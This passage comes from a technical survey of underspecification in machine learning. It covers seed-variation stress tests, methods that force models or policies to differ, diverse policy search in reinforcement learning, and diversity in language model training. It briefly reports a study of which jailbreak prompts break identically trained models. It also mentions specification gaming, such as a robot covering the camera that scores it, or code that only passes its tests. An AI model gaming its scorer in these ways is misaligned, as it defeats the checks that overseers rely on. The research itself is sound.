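One of the simplest examples from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic forecast. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. If cases grow at 0.25 a day, a four-day infection with β = 0.5 and a ten-day infection with β = 0.35 both fit the counts. But in the standard model, the four-day infection peaks with about 15% of the population infected at once and the ten-day infection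 with about 36%. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulation, forecasts that fitted the early data equally well had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The forecast produced by training depended on the arbitrary starting value of D.

For neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues used a sampling protocol:

1. Train the same model several times, usually changing only the random seed, the number that determines things like the network's starting weights.
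2. Confirm that all the copies score nearly the same on held-out data.
3. Run stress tests, which check behaviour that the application needs but the held-out score doesn't measure.
4. Compare the spread on the stress tests with the spread on the ordinary test.

The researchers also check whether the ordinary score predicts the stress-test result. If it does, the copies weren't really equal, and the tolerance was too loose.

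### Fifty image classifiers and a hundred language predictors

For images, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, which means they trained each copy further on a narrower task, starting from the same pre-trained network. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

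| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Objects in varied settings | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. Copies of the larger model varied less on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast, so increasing scale didn't consistently reduce the variation.

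The spread also depends heavily on the stress test. Testing ResNet-50 only with altered brightness would have revealed little variation. Copies with similar average accuracy can also label individual images differently. On average, two ResNet-50 copies gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary test images and 51% of the photographs of objects in varied settings.

The team trained five copies of the language model BERT from scratch and fine-tuned each one 20 times, giving 100 predictors for each task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. The stress test compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The researchers measured the correlation between each predictor's ratings and the real percentage of women in each profession. A predictor that ignored gender would show no correlation.

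All 100 predictors did the main task about equally well, with ratings that correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. Their correlation with the employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. A developer could therefore have picked a much less stereotyped predictor with almost no loss of accuracy. But no predictor had a correlation near zero on either task, so retraining alone didn't produce one that ignored gender.

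### When every copy fails in the same way

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecified failures from structural ones. A failure is structural if a model with the right behaviour can't get the best score. We have been calling this misspecification. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous, so the ink was useful evidence in the training images, and a model that ignored it would have scored lower. Retraining with another seed wouldn't help, because every high-scoring copy would learn to use the ink.

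A failure is due to underspecification when a model with the right behaviour would have scored just as well, but training happened to return a different one. The developer can then add a requirement for the right behaviour without losing accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues found a likely case in a system that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. The 15 versions they trained relied to very different degrees on the time of day and on which laboratory tests doctors had ordered. Both partly reflect hospital routine, which can change. In a preliminary experiment, the team removed all the time information, and the model performed just as well on the ordinary test.

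A wide spread across seeds is good evidence that a pipeline is underspecified, but a narrow spread is weaker evidence that it isn't. If every copy fails in the same way, the failure may be structural, or training may consistently find one of several solutions that score equally well.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) uses a dataset of images that each combine four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In the training images, any one tile is enough to determine the correct label. In each of the four test sets, only one tile still matches the label. Ordinary training produced models that were almost perfect when that tile was the digit and no better than chance otherwise. Any of the other three tiles would also have predicted the training labels, but someone who retrained with new seeds and saw the same result every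 time might wrongly conclude that the data forced the network to read the digits.

D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that their method underestimates the problem. They expect that varying other choices, such as the optimisation algorithm, would reveal a much larger set of models, and they call for more systematic ways of mapping it. Retraining samples only the models that ordinary training tends to produce, so researchers who want to find other high-scoring models have to deliberately train models to behave differently from one another.

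### Penalising models that rely on the same features

Teney and colleagues define the degree of underspecification as a ratio of volumes:

**degree of underspecification = volume of H′ ÷ volume of H**

H contains every model that the chosen architecture can represent. H′ is the largest subset of H whose members all have low error on the training and validation data but almost always make different predictions in new conditions. The size of H′ relative to H is the Rashomon ratio with the added requirement that the models' predictions differ.

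Taken literally, the requirement is too strict for the yes-or-no labels that Teney and colleagues consider. At least two of any three models must give the same answer to each input, so three models can't all disagree with one another almost everywhere. Their method uses a weaker condition and never computes the ratio.

It trains several models at once and penalises pairs that respond to the same features. A model's input gradient lists how much its output would change if each pixel changed slightly. For each pair of models and each training image, the penalty is:

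**cos²(input gradient of model 1, input gradient of model 2)**

If images have only two pixels, a model that uses only the left pixel has the gradient (1, 0), and one that uses only the right pixel has (0, 1). These gradients are orthogonal (at right angles), so the penalty is 0. Two models that both use only the left pixel get the maximum penalty of 1. If one model uses the left pixel and the other uses both equally, the penalty is 0.5.

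With realistic image sizes, models can avoid this penalty by each becoming sensitive to a few isolated pixels, or to patterns that never occur in photographs. The models may then behave identically on every real image. Teney and colleagues therefore use unlabelled images to learn the directions in which real images vary, and add a second penalty for any gradient that points elsewhere.

The results on the collages show that both penalties matter. For each of the four test sets, the researchers took the accuracy of the best model in the group, and the table gives the average of the four figures.

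| Training method | Number of models | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 62.5% |
| Orthogonal gradients only | 8 | 63.0% |
| Orthogonal gradients only | 1,024 | 71.9% |
| Orthogonal gradients and realistic inputs | 8 | 76.2% |
| The same, then fine-tuning | 8 | 84.8% |
| Upper bound, training on each test condition | n/a | 85.5% |

Eight models with both penalties covered more of the possible solutions than 1,024 models with only the gradient penalty. These figures depend on knowing which model is best for each condition.

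A second experiment compared new seeds with forced diversity more directly. The Camelyon17 dataset contains images of tissue, some with tumours, and the test images come from hospitals that contributed no training images. Teney and colleagues froze most of a trained network and retrained only the final classifier. With new seeds, accuracy at the new hospitals stayed at about 68.4%. With the gradient penalty, some models scored above that figure and others below it. With both penalties and some further steps, the best model reached 82.5%. The frozen part of the network already contained the useful information, but ordinary training produced classifiers that didn't use it, whatever the seed.

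### Counting the models that still learn

Teney and colleagues also propose using their method to measure how underspecified a task is. When they trained many models under both penalties, only some reached a low error, and the number that did could serve as the measure. They left testing this to future work.

Their collage results suggest one difficulty, which is that the method may count more ways to do a task than a person would. Each image contains four tiles that predict the label, so a person looking at the collages would probably count four ways. The method worked well with anywhere from 4 to 24 models, with larger groups dividing the tiles into finer features, and broke down only above 24. The researchers had separately estimated that the images vary in about 24 independent ways, which in their theory is the largest number of models that can satisfy both penalties. A count of 24 would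 therefore reflect how finely the models can divide the images.

### Heads that agree on old data and differ on new data

A related method, DivDis, compares predictions instead of gradients. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) explains it with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. One classifier could recognise the animals and another the backgrounds. Both would be perfectly accurate on these photographs but would disagree about a cow on sand.

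DivDis trains one network with several heads, which are separate output layers that share the rest of the network. Every head learns to label the training photographs correctly. The heads also make predictions on unlabelled photographs from the new conditions, and the method penalises the mutual information between each pair of heads' predictions. Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's, and it is zero when the two are statistically independent.

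Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't work as well. If one head recognised the background and another always gave the opposite answer on the new photographs, they would disagree every time but rely on the same feature. The mutual information penalty discourages this arrangement because one head's answer would determine the other's.

After training, a person labels a few of the photographs on which the heads disagree most, and the developer keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly. Lee and colleagues usually used two heads and 16 labels. In their hardest bird test, the training photographs showed waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land. They measured each model's accuracy on its worst group, the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately. DivDis reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two independently trained models.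 Using the extra labels to choose between those two models raised the figure only to 36.0%, so most of the gain came from the forced diversity.

DivDis also reached 90.4% on Camelyon17, compared with 86.7% for the best earlier method that uses unlabelled data. It did less well on a set of celebrity photographs, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. A competing method reached 81.1% there, but its developers had tuned it with labels that identified the groups.

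The most relevant experiment for measuring underspecification is a small one by Lee and colleagues. They chose training points that left half of a plane ambiguous, then trained 20 heads that could each draw one straight boundary. Together the heads spanned the range of straight boundaries that fitted the data. Nobody can check coverage this way for a large image network, because the full range is unknown.

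The unlabelled photographs determine which differences DivDis can find. Lee and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if they make the same predictions on all of these photographs. If none of the photographs showed a cow on sand or a camel on grass, the animal classifier and the background classifier would count as equivalent.

### Three breast cancer models with different genes

Scientists sometimes train a model to predict a disease and then look at which genes it relies on. Chak and Anderson (2026), in *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets*, tested how far that list depends on the particular model. They trained ten ordinary models on METABRIC, a dataset of gene activity in breast tumours. They then trained three more models one after another, each with an added penalty for resembling earlier ones:

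**loss of the new model + α · average of 1 / (1 + distance from each earlier model)**

With α at 0.01, the penalty for one earlier model is 0.01 at a distance of zero and 0.001 at a distance of nine. The distance depended on how much the models' 25 most important genes overlapped.

The ten ordinary models already differed somewhat. Their top-25 lists contained 65 different genes in total, nine of which were on every list. No gene was on more than one of the three new lists, so together they contained 75. The new models' test accuracies were 82.2%, 78.2% and 80.6%, all within the range of the ordinary models.

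Of the 75 genes on the new lists, 26 were also in the top 25 of at least one of the ten ordinary models, which contradicts the statement in the paper's conclusion that the new lists are entirely disjoint from the ordinary ones. The overlap isn't surprising, because Chak and Anderson had mistakenly started the sequence from a model outside the ten, so nothing penalised overlap with the ten. The other 49 genes still support their main point that retraining ten times had missed many of the alternatives.

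Chak and Anderson suggest, but haven't tested, that the method could also measure underspecification. As the sequence grows, it should get harder to train a new model that scores well and still differs from the earlier ones. If scores fall quickly, the data may allow few alternatives, and if they stay high for many rounds, the pipeline may be underspecified.

Their three models show why it could be hard to apply. The main prediction loss improved from 0.284 to 0.233 to 0.175, while test accuracy showed no clear trend. But the sparsity loss, which is meant to limit how many genes a model draws on, was about seven times as high for the last model as for the ordinary ones. The rate of decline would therefore depend on which score we follow, as well as on α and the quality of the search. A poor search could make an objective look more tightly specified than it is.

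### Results from language models

Few researchers have repeated these experiments on large language models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which compares three fine-tuning seeds in a study of cognitive biases, attributes this to the cost of fine-tuning. The results so far are mixed.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest match to D'Amour and colleagues' findings, though its models have at most a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. All 150 models received the same safety training, but which safety-test prompts a model failed depended much more on its pretraining run than on its data. The average correlation between models' failures was 0.984 for models from the same run, 0.811 when only the pretraining seed differed, and 0.779 when the data differed as well. A developer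 who retrains a model on the same data therefore can't assume that the old list of weaknesses still applies. D'Amour and colleagues had derived a similar result in theory for a simple network, where a small change to the inputs, chosen to harm one trained network, could triple its error while hardly affecting another that had started from different random weights.

Models with equal accuracy can also disagree on individual answers. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with two fine-tuned models that are both 60% accurate but make the same prediction only 20% of the time. This is the smallest overlap possible at that accuracy, so the example is better read as an extreme case than a typical one.

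There is some evidence that larger models differ less from one training run to another, at least on average. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word predictions of models trained from different seeds. The predictions diverged partway through training, then converged again in larger models but not in smaller ones. They converged faster and more reliably for common words and grammatical words such as "the" than for rare words and words that carry content, so models that agree well on average could still differ greatly on unusual inputs.

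One experiment showed the reverse of the usual pattern, with different scores but similar behaviour. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a model with 35 billion parameters, fine-tuned with three seeds to reason in Greek. Accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points, but all three copies reasoned entirely in Greek, and their reasoning averaged between 132 and 152 words. Because their scores weren't equal, these copies would fail the second step of D'Amour and colleagues' protocol, which shows that retraining doesn't always produce several members of the same high-scoring set.

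Answers can also agree when the objective is unclear. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested coding models on deliberately vague programming tasks, sampling each model repeatedly instead of retraining it. On one set of short Python problems, between 50% and 73% of the vague tasks produced ten programs with indistinguishable behaviour. The models had settled on one reading of the task, often the wrong one. This is a problem for any method that treats disagreement as the warning sign, including ensembles of reward models.

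### From classifiers to agents

An agent's actions determine which situations it meets later, so small differences between policies can build up, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph has no effect on the next. If two policies choose different actions in 1% of situations and each step is independent, they will make the same choices throughout a 100-step run only about 37% of the time. Two agents can therefore get quite different results even when they agree on single decisions often enough that two classifiers would be nearly interchangeable.

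Chance affects each run, which also makes agents harder to compare. Gross, Betten and Spieker avoided this in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* by using software that calculates every state a policy can reach and how likely each one is. They trained 100 neural networks to imitate an expert driver in a small simulated taxi world, changing only the seed. The taxi had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. Of the 100 policies, 82 completed all five jobs with certainty and behaved identically. The other 18 showed nine different behaviours, and none completed all five jobs reliably.

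The researchers then gave five of the 82 identical policies more jobs. The table shows each policy's chance of finishing them all.

| Jobs | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 87.5% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 17.6% | 94% |
| 8 | 0% | 23% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

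A search that compared behaviour only in the five-job world could have discarded four of these policies as duplicates and kept one that always fails at seven jobs. An auditor would have to run the policies in changed conditions or look inside the networks to tell them apart.

Inspecting the networks isn't yet a reliable substitute for running them. The five policies differed in which inputs they relied on most, such as fuel or position, but Gross, Betten and Spieker leave open which internal differences lead to which failures. The policies could, however, be combined to complete the longer task. When the researchers allowed the taxi, in each state, any action that at least one of the five would take, some way of choosing among these actions completed all ten jobs with certainty.

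The taxi policies learned by copying one expert, which leaves little room for different strategies. An agent rewarded for completing five jobs would earn the same reward for any route that completed them without running out of fuel, so we shouldn't conclude that 82 agents trained on a reward would also behave identically. In most reinforcement learning, each agent gathers its own experience as it trains, so a new seed changes the training data as well as the starting weights. Its effect could therefore be larger than in a classifier.

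The classification experiments show that retraining can miss alternatives that a deliberate search finds, but they are much weaker evidence about exploits. Relying on the background of a photograph resembles specification gaming, but a classifier can't change the labels it is scored against in the way that a cleaning robot can cover the camera that scores it. A wide spread on pixelated photographs therefore doesn't indicate how many ways an agent could cheat.

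Methods that train classifiers to disagree also need some adaptation before they work on agents. DivDis can compare all its heads on one fixed set of photographs, but two agents that act differently soon face different situations. A search for different policies therefore has to compare the routes the agents take or the states they reach.

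## Algorithms that search for different high-scoring policies

### Why ordinary training returns one policy

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average return. The return of a mixture of policies is just the average of their returns, so an agent gains nothing by keeping a second behaviour that scores equally well.

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three actions, where A and B earn 1 point and C earns nothing. Any mixture of A and B gets the top score, but training tends to drift towards one of them. Standard methods raise the probability of actions that earned reward, so if the agent happens to try A more often than B, they also reinforce A more often.

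Retraining samples only the solutions that the optimiser tends to find. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, trained ten policies for simulated walking robots on the score alone. The ten together coped with disturbances no better than a single policy, which suggests that training had found the same solution ten times. In earlier work, Zahavy and colleagues rewarded a simulated dog for standing, and it always stood on four legs. When they also rewarded policies for differing from one another, the dog learned several ways of standing on three legs and still scored highly.

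### Maximising difference above a pass mark

Both of these papers treat the tolerance as a constraint. The 2021 method adds policies one at a time, while DOMiNO trains the whole set together, but the problem is the same:

**maximise Diversity(π₁, …, πₙ), subject to v(πᵢ) ≥ α · v\* for every policy πᵢ**

Here v(πᵢ) is the average score of policy πᵢ, and v\* is the best possible average score. Nobody knows v\* in advance, so one policy is trained on the score alone, and its average score serves as the estimate.

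DOMiNO summarises each policy by ψ, a list of average features such as joint positions and speeds. Its simplest diversity measure adds up the squared distance from each policy's ψ to the nearest other ψ, then halves the total. Because only the nearest neighbour counts, a policy that duplicates another contributes zero to the total, even if it is far from most of the set.

Diversity is a property of whole runs, but a learning agent needs a reward at each step. DOMiNO gets one from the gradient of the diversity measure, which indicates how much diversity would rise if the policy spent slightly more time in a given situation:

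**diversity reward = φ(s, a) · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)**

φ(s, a) lists the features of the current step, and ψⱼ belongs to the nearest other policy. Suppose the features record only which foot a robot is standing on, with (1, 0) for the left and (0, 1) for the right. If the policy spends 60% of its time on the left foot and its nearest neighbour spends 50%, the difference is (0.1, −0.1). Each step on the left foot then earns 0.1 and each step on the right foot costs 0.1, so the policy learns to favour the left foot even more.

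A Lagrange multiplier, μ, balances this reward against the score. Each policy has its own, except the one that trains on the score alone:

**total reward = σ(μ) · score reward + (1 − σ(μ)) · diversity reward**

The function σ converts any number into a weight between 0 and 1. The algorithm adjusts μ to reduce σ(μ) · (v(πᵢ) − α · v\*). For a policy that scores 85 when the best score is 100 and α is 0.9, one update works like this:

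1. The pass mark is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the policy is 5 points short.
2. Training starts with μ = 0, which gives both rewards a weight of 0.5.
3. The slope of σ(μ) · (85 − 90) with respect to μ is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−5) = −1.25.
4. The algorithm moves μ in the opposite direction to the slope. With a step size of 0.001, μ rises to 0.00125.
5. The weight on the score rises to 0.5003, and the weight on diversity falls to 0.4997.

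If the policy stayed 5 points short, about 330 of these updates would raise the weight on the score to 0.6. (DOMiNO uses an optimiser that rescales each step, so its numbers would differ.) Once the policy scores above 90, the updates reverse and the weight shifts back towards diversity. The algorithm can give up any score above the pass mark for more diversity, so policies tend to settle close to that mark.

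Zahavy and colleagues tried balancing reward and variety with a fixed weight, which is simpler, but it worked badly. Across the range of weights they tried, the results jumped from varied policies that scored poorly to high-scoring policies with no variety.

### One network with a hidden code

SMERL, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a single network to produce several behaviours. Grillotti, Faldor and colleagues (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic*, describe how it works. The network receives a code z along with the current state. The codes have no meaning at first. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the states the agent visits and guesses which code it was given. The agent earns a bonus for being easy to identify:

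**bonus = log q(z | s) − log p(z)**

q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct code, and p(z) is the chance of drawing that code. With five equally likely codes, p(z) is 0.2. If the robot's posture makes the discriminator 80% sure of the correct code, the bonus is log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. If the discriminator can only guess, the bonus is zero. Agents that behave alike are hard to tell apart, so each code comes to stand for a different behaviour.

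SMERL adds a diversity bonus only when a policy's return is within a set margof the best return. If the best return is 100 and the margin is 10, a policy with a return of 95 trains on the ordinary reward plus the bonus multiplied by a fixed weight, while a policy with a return of 85 trains on the ordinary reward alone. SMERL switches the bonus on or off at this threshold, whereas DOMiNO adjusts its weights gradually.

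SMERL's bonus is a poor measure of how different the behaviours are. With five codes, it can't exceed log 5, about 1.61, and the agent reaches that maximum once the discriminator can identify the code with certainty. Holding an arm at five slightly different angles could be enough to do this. *Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) reports a similar problem with DIAYN, the earlier method that the bonus comes from. Robots that were supposed to learn different ways of handling objects instead varied their joint angles in empty space, without affecting the objects.

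The fixed weight also needs careful tuning. Zahavy and colleagues tested SMERL's switching rule with DOMiNO's diversity reward in place of the discriminator. A weight that worked for ten policies produced no variety with any other number of policies they tested.

### Keeping the best policy in each cell of a grid

Archive methods such as MAP-Elites, which dates from 2015, store many separate policies. The designer first chooses a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers that summarises what a policy does. For a two-legged robot, it could be the share of time that each foot touches the ground. Dividing each share into ten bands gives a grid of 100 cells. In its basic form, the algorithm then repeats four steps:

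1. Copy a policy from the grid and change its parameters at random.
2. Run the new policy and record its score and descriptor.
3. Find the cell that matches the descriptor.
4. Store the new policy if the cell is empty or if it outscores the policy already there.

Suppose a new policy scores 85, with its left foot down 12% of the time and its right foot down 61%. If the policy already in the grid cell for those percentages scores 80, the new one replaces it, even if a policy in another cell scores 100.

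The grid has no pass mark, so to measure breadth an analyst would have to set one and count the policies that reach it. The usual summary of an archive is the QD score, which *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) defines as the total score of all the policies in the archive, including those that would fall below a pass mark. An archive with 100 policies that each score 50 has a QD score of 5,000, higher than the 4,000 of an archive with 40 policies that each score 100, even though no policy in the first archive would reach a pass mark of 90.

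An empty cell is also hard to interpret, because it can mean that no policy behaves that way or that the search failed to find one. Grillotti and colleagues built QDAC, a method that takes a requested behaviour as input and learns to score as well as it can while matching the request. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running forwards. QDAC could still make it run backwards on request, while three archive methods failed to. Running backwards wouldn't meet a high reward threshold, but the result shows that an archive can have gaps where a policy exists. QDAC isn't reliably more complete either, since two of the archive methods matched the requested behaviours better than its basic version did on a jumping task.

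### Learning what counts as different

A grid can only separate behaviours by features its designer thought of. AutoQD instead derives its features from occupancy measures, which record how a policy divides its time among states and actions.

AutoQD passes each state and action through many cosine functions with random settings, then averages the results over the policy's runs, giving earlier steps more weight. This produces a long list of numbers for each policy. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that the distance between two policies' lists approximates a standard distance between their occupancy measures, and that the approximation improves with more runs and more cosines. AutoQD then finds the few directions in which the lists vary most, counting high-scoring policies more heavily, and uses these directions as the axes of the grid. It recalculates the axes as the archive fills.

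Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compared AutoQD with five other methods on six simulated robots. In one comparison, they placed every method's policies in a grid defined by hand-designed descriptors. AutoQD had the highest total score on all six robots, even though one of the other methods had searched that grid directly. On Ant, a four-legged robot, AutoQD's total was 3.6 million and that method's was 1.8 million, so the direct search had reached only about half of an achievable total.

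They also calculated the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different policies in a set. The score is 1 if all the policies behave identically and equals the size of the set if they have nothing in common.

| Robot | AutoQD | Hand-designed grid | SMERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 72.4 | 39.5 | 1.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.3 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Hopper | 4.5 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Swimmer | 16.9 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
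| Walker2d | 8.4 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| BipedalWalker | 12.2 | 1.6 | 5.5 |

If we treated these figures as measurements of the objective, we would conclude that Ant's allows anywhere from one to 72 behaviours, depending on the method. Part of the gap arises because SMERL trains a fixed number of policies, which caps its score. The Vendi score also doesn't require policies to reach a minimum reward. Many of AutoQD's HalfCheetah policies slid forwards slowly with small joint movements, so they added variety but earned little reward. On Walker2d, AutoQD focused too much on the feet and missed behaviours that involve lifting the whole leg.

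### What happens when the tolerance loosens

Zahavy and colleagues trained DOMiNO with values of α from 0.5 to 0.9. Diversity usually increased as α fell, as expected, but it sometimes decreased on a task that rewarded walking. They suggest that walking at half the target performance may be less stable, leaving fewer ways to do it, and that DOMiNO mostly finds policies just above the minimum required score.

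Lowering the pass mark can't reduce the greatest achievable diversity, because every policy that passes at 0.9 also passes at 0.5. If a search finds less diversity at a lower pass mark, it must have missed something. An auditor can easily check for this by running the search at several pass marks, without knowing the true range. Finding no drop wouldn't prove that the search was complete.

Another version of DOMiNO comes closer to measuring breadth. It sets a target distance, and the diversity reward falls to zero once a policy is that far from its nearest neighbour. In one experiment, Zahavy and colleagues removed the pass mark and trained sets of different sizes. Small sets kept their scores even at large target distances, but larger sets did so only at smaller distances. An analyst could use this method to count how many policies fit at a given spacing before scores fall, a measure similar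 to a covering number.

Any such count would still depend on the features used to compare policies. DOMiNO trained one group of policies to differ in joint positions and speeds, and another to differ in features learned by the network. The first group was more diverse when measured by joint positions and speeds (1.21 compared with 1.01), but the second was more diverse when measured by the learned features (2.35 compared with 2.14).

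### Varied policies and disturbed robots

Zahavy and colleagues tested whether having varied policies helps simulated robots cope with change. They altered the robots and their surroundings, for example by repeatedly disabling two joints, then tried each of DOMiNO's ten policies ten times, chose the best one and ran it 40 more times. When the disturbances were small, this policy scored about the same as one trained only to maximize the score, but when they were large it scored 1.5 to 2 times as high. Grillotti and colleagues found that QDAC could keep a simulated humanoid walking, with a return above 5,000, after its left knee motor had failed completely.

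These results are good evidence that the variety is useful, but little evidence about breadth. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis changed the friction under BipedalWalker and summed the returns of each method's best policy across the friction levels. AutoQD scored 1,430 with an effective number of 12.2 policies, SMERL scored 496 with 5.5, and DvD-ES scored 1,204 with only 1.1. One robust policy can outscore several fragile ones, so how well a set adapts doesn't tell us how many behaviours an objective allows.

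### When a diversity search gets stuck

Braun and colleagues point out that most work on these methods, including the related 2024 method DUPLEX, has focused on robots moving through open space. A walking robot can change its gait gradually without losing much reward. Handling objects is harder because moving from one strategy to another often means passing through collisions or failed attempts.

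They tested DOMiNO on four tasks with a simulated robot arm: steering a rod through a maze, pushing a cube, flipping a cube and pressing a button. On the button task, DOMiNO trained five policies together and rewarded them for using different parts of the arm, but often all five pressed the button with the same part. Retraining from a new random start changed the part, but again the policies often all used the same one. Here retraining revealed alternatives that a deliberate search had missed, the opposite of what happened with the image classifiers. An auditor should therefore repeat the diversity search from several random starts.

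Braun and colleagues traced the problem to exploration. DOMiNO's agents explore by making small changes to their actions, so they rarely find a completely different strategy. Braun and colleagues instead begin with an evolutionary algorithm that searches for a varied set of high-scoring whole movements, each described by a smooth curve with a few control points. Ordinary training then turns these movements into policies that can react to what happens. Half of each training batch comes from the best movements of the first stage and half from new experience. The diversity reward stays on during this second stage, because the policies became similar again when it was removed.

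With the same total amount of simulated experience, this approach produced 1.5 times the diversity of the strongest competing method, at similar task performance. In another test with a much higher collision penalty, DOMiNO's policies stopped touching the button and scored close to zero, while all the policies from the two-stage method still pressed it.

Their work also shows how much the search depends on its estimate of the best score. They use the highest average that any policy has reached so far, which made training more stable than using one policy's current result. But this estimate is too low if the search hasn't found the best policy. If the best score found is 100 and the true best is 120, a search with α at 0.9 accepts policies that score 90, although the threshold should be 108. The resulting map would include policies that don't belong in the high-scoring set and might omit the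 best ones.

### What a calibration would need

None of these studies establishes how much of the set of high-scoring policies its search covered. A designer who wants a robot to survive a broken motor can succeed with ten useful gaits, whether the objective allows 11 or 11,000. In 2021, Zahavy and colleagues judged variety only by watching the policies move, and noted that researchers had no agreed way to measure how varied policies are. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis call one of their scores "ground truth", but that score is defined on the hand-designed grid, and nobody knows how much of the grid could be filled.

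Each policy found proves that the objective allows that behaviour, so the results give a lower limit on breadth. To learn how far the true breadth might exceed that limit, researchers would have to test the search on problems where they already know every high-scoring policy. The six-by-six grid with 252 equally short paths is one such problem. A method that trains ten policies, each following one path, can find at most 4% of those paths.

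For a continuous feature, a linear program can find the full range across high-scoring policies. In the warehouse example, policies within 1% of the best score spent between 70.1% and 90% of their time by the stairwell. A search whose policies ranged from 75% to 85% would have covered about half of that range and missed the worst case.

The tests would need hard problems as well as easy ones, since DOMiNO did well at walking and badly at pressing buttons. A useful set would include strategies separated by heavy penalties and strategies an agent can reach only through a long sequence of correct actions. Mazes with a known number of routes would be a reasonable start. Researchers could then check how the share of strategies found changes with the search budget, the number of policies and the choice of features. The tests would also have to resemble the objective the auditor cares about, because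 a search that found 90% of the routes in a maze could still do much worse on a coding task.

### Language models and the narrowing of acceptable answers

A language model's policy is a probability distribution over responses, so one model can hold many behaviours at once. Standard preference training tends to narrow them. It rewards responses that a reward model rates highly and penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, start from the known solution to this problem:

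**new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)**

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a question has two equally good answers, and the original model gives the first 90% of the time and the second 10%. If their rewards are equal, they stay at 90% and 10%, however high that reward is. With β at 0.01, the value Pan and colleagues used, a reward difference of only 0.02 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by about 7.4. An acceptable answer can therefore be rare because the original model seldom gave it, or because the reward model rated it slightly lower.

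Without the penalty, the objective doesn't reward variety. If every acceptable answer earns 1 and every other answer earns 0, a model that always gives the same acceptable answer gets the best possible score.

Pan and colleagues propose maximising entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability, while keeping the average reward at least as high as standard training would. The solution drops the original probabilities:

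**new probability ∝ exp(λ × reward)**

Here λ is a constant that depends on the required reward. The two equally good answers now each get 50%. The paper also tests an intermediate version that keeps some influence from the original model, which could give a split such as 75% to 25%.

The experiments used four models with one to eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Standard preference training reduced response variety in three of the four. The entropy method produced more variety than standard training in all four, with quality at least as high, but the gains were modest. For the seven-billion-parameter model, the variety score rose from 37.0 to 38.7, while quality was almost unchanged at 7.90 and 7.92. The variety score combines differences in vocabulary, meaning and sentence structure, so it could miss a difference that matters, such as whether a program solves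 the task or merely passes the tests.

The quality requirement applies only to the average, so the model can still give some bad answers. This caused trouble when Pan and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems. Entropy rose so far that rewards fell sharply, and they had to restrict the entropy term to correct answers.

GX-Chen and colleagues instead replace the single reward function with several that might each be right. The model gives a few answers to each question, and each reward function counts only the best of them, so varying the answers can raise the average score. Suppose one function accepts only answer A, another accepts only answer B, and the model gives two answers. A model that always answers A satisfies only the first function, for an average of 0.5. A model that picks A or B at random each time has a 75% chance of satisfying each function, for an expected average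 of 0.75.

They tested this on mathematics problems with four reward functions, each of which accepted correct answers within a different range of lengths. Ordinary training mostly produced answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. The new method produced answers in all four ranges and was just as accurate. But the researchers had specified the ranges in advance, so the experiment shows that training can preserve kinds of variety someone has already described, but not that it can discover new ones.

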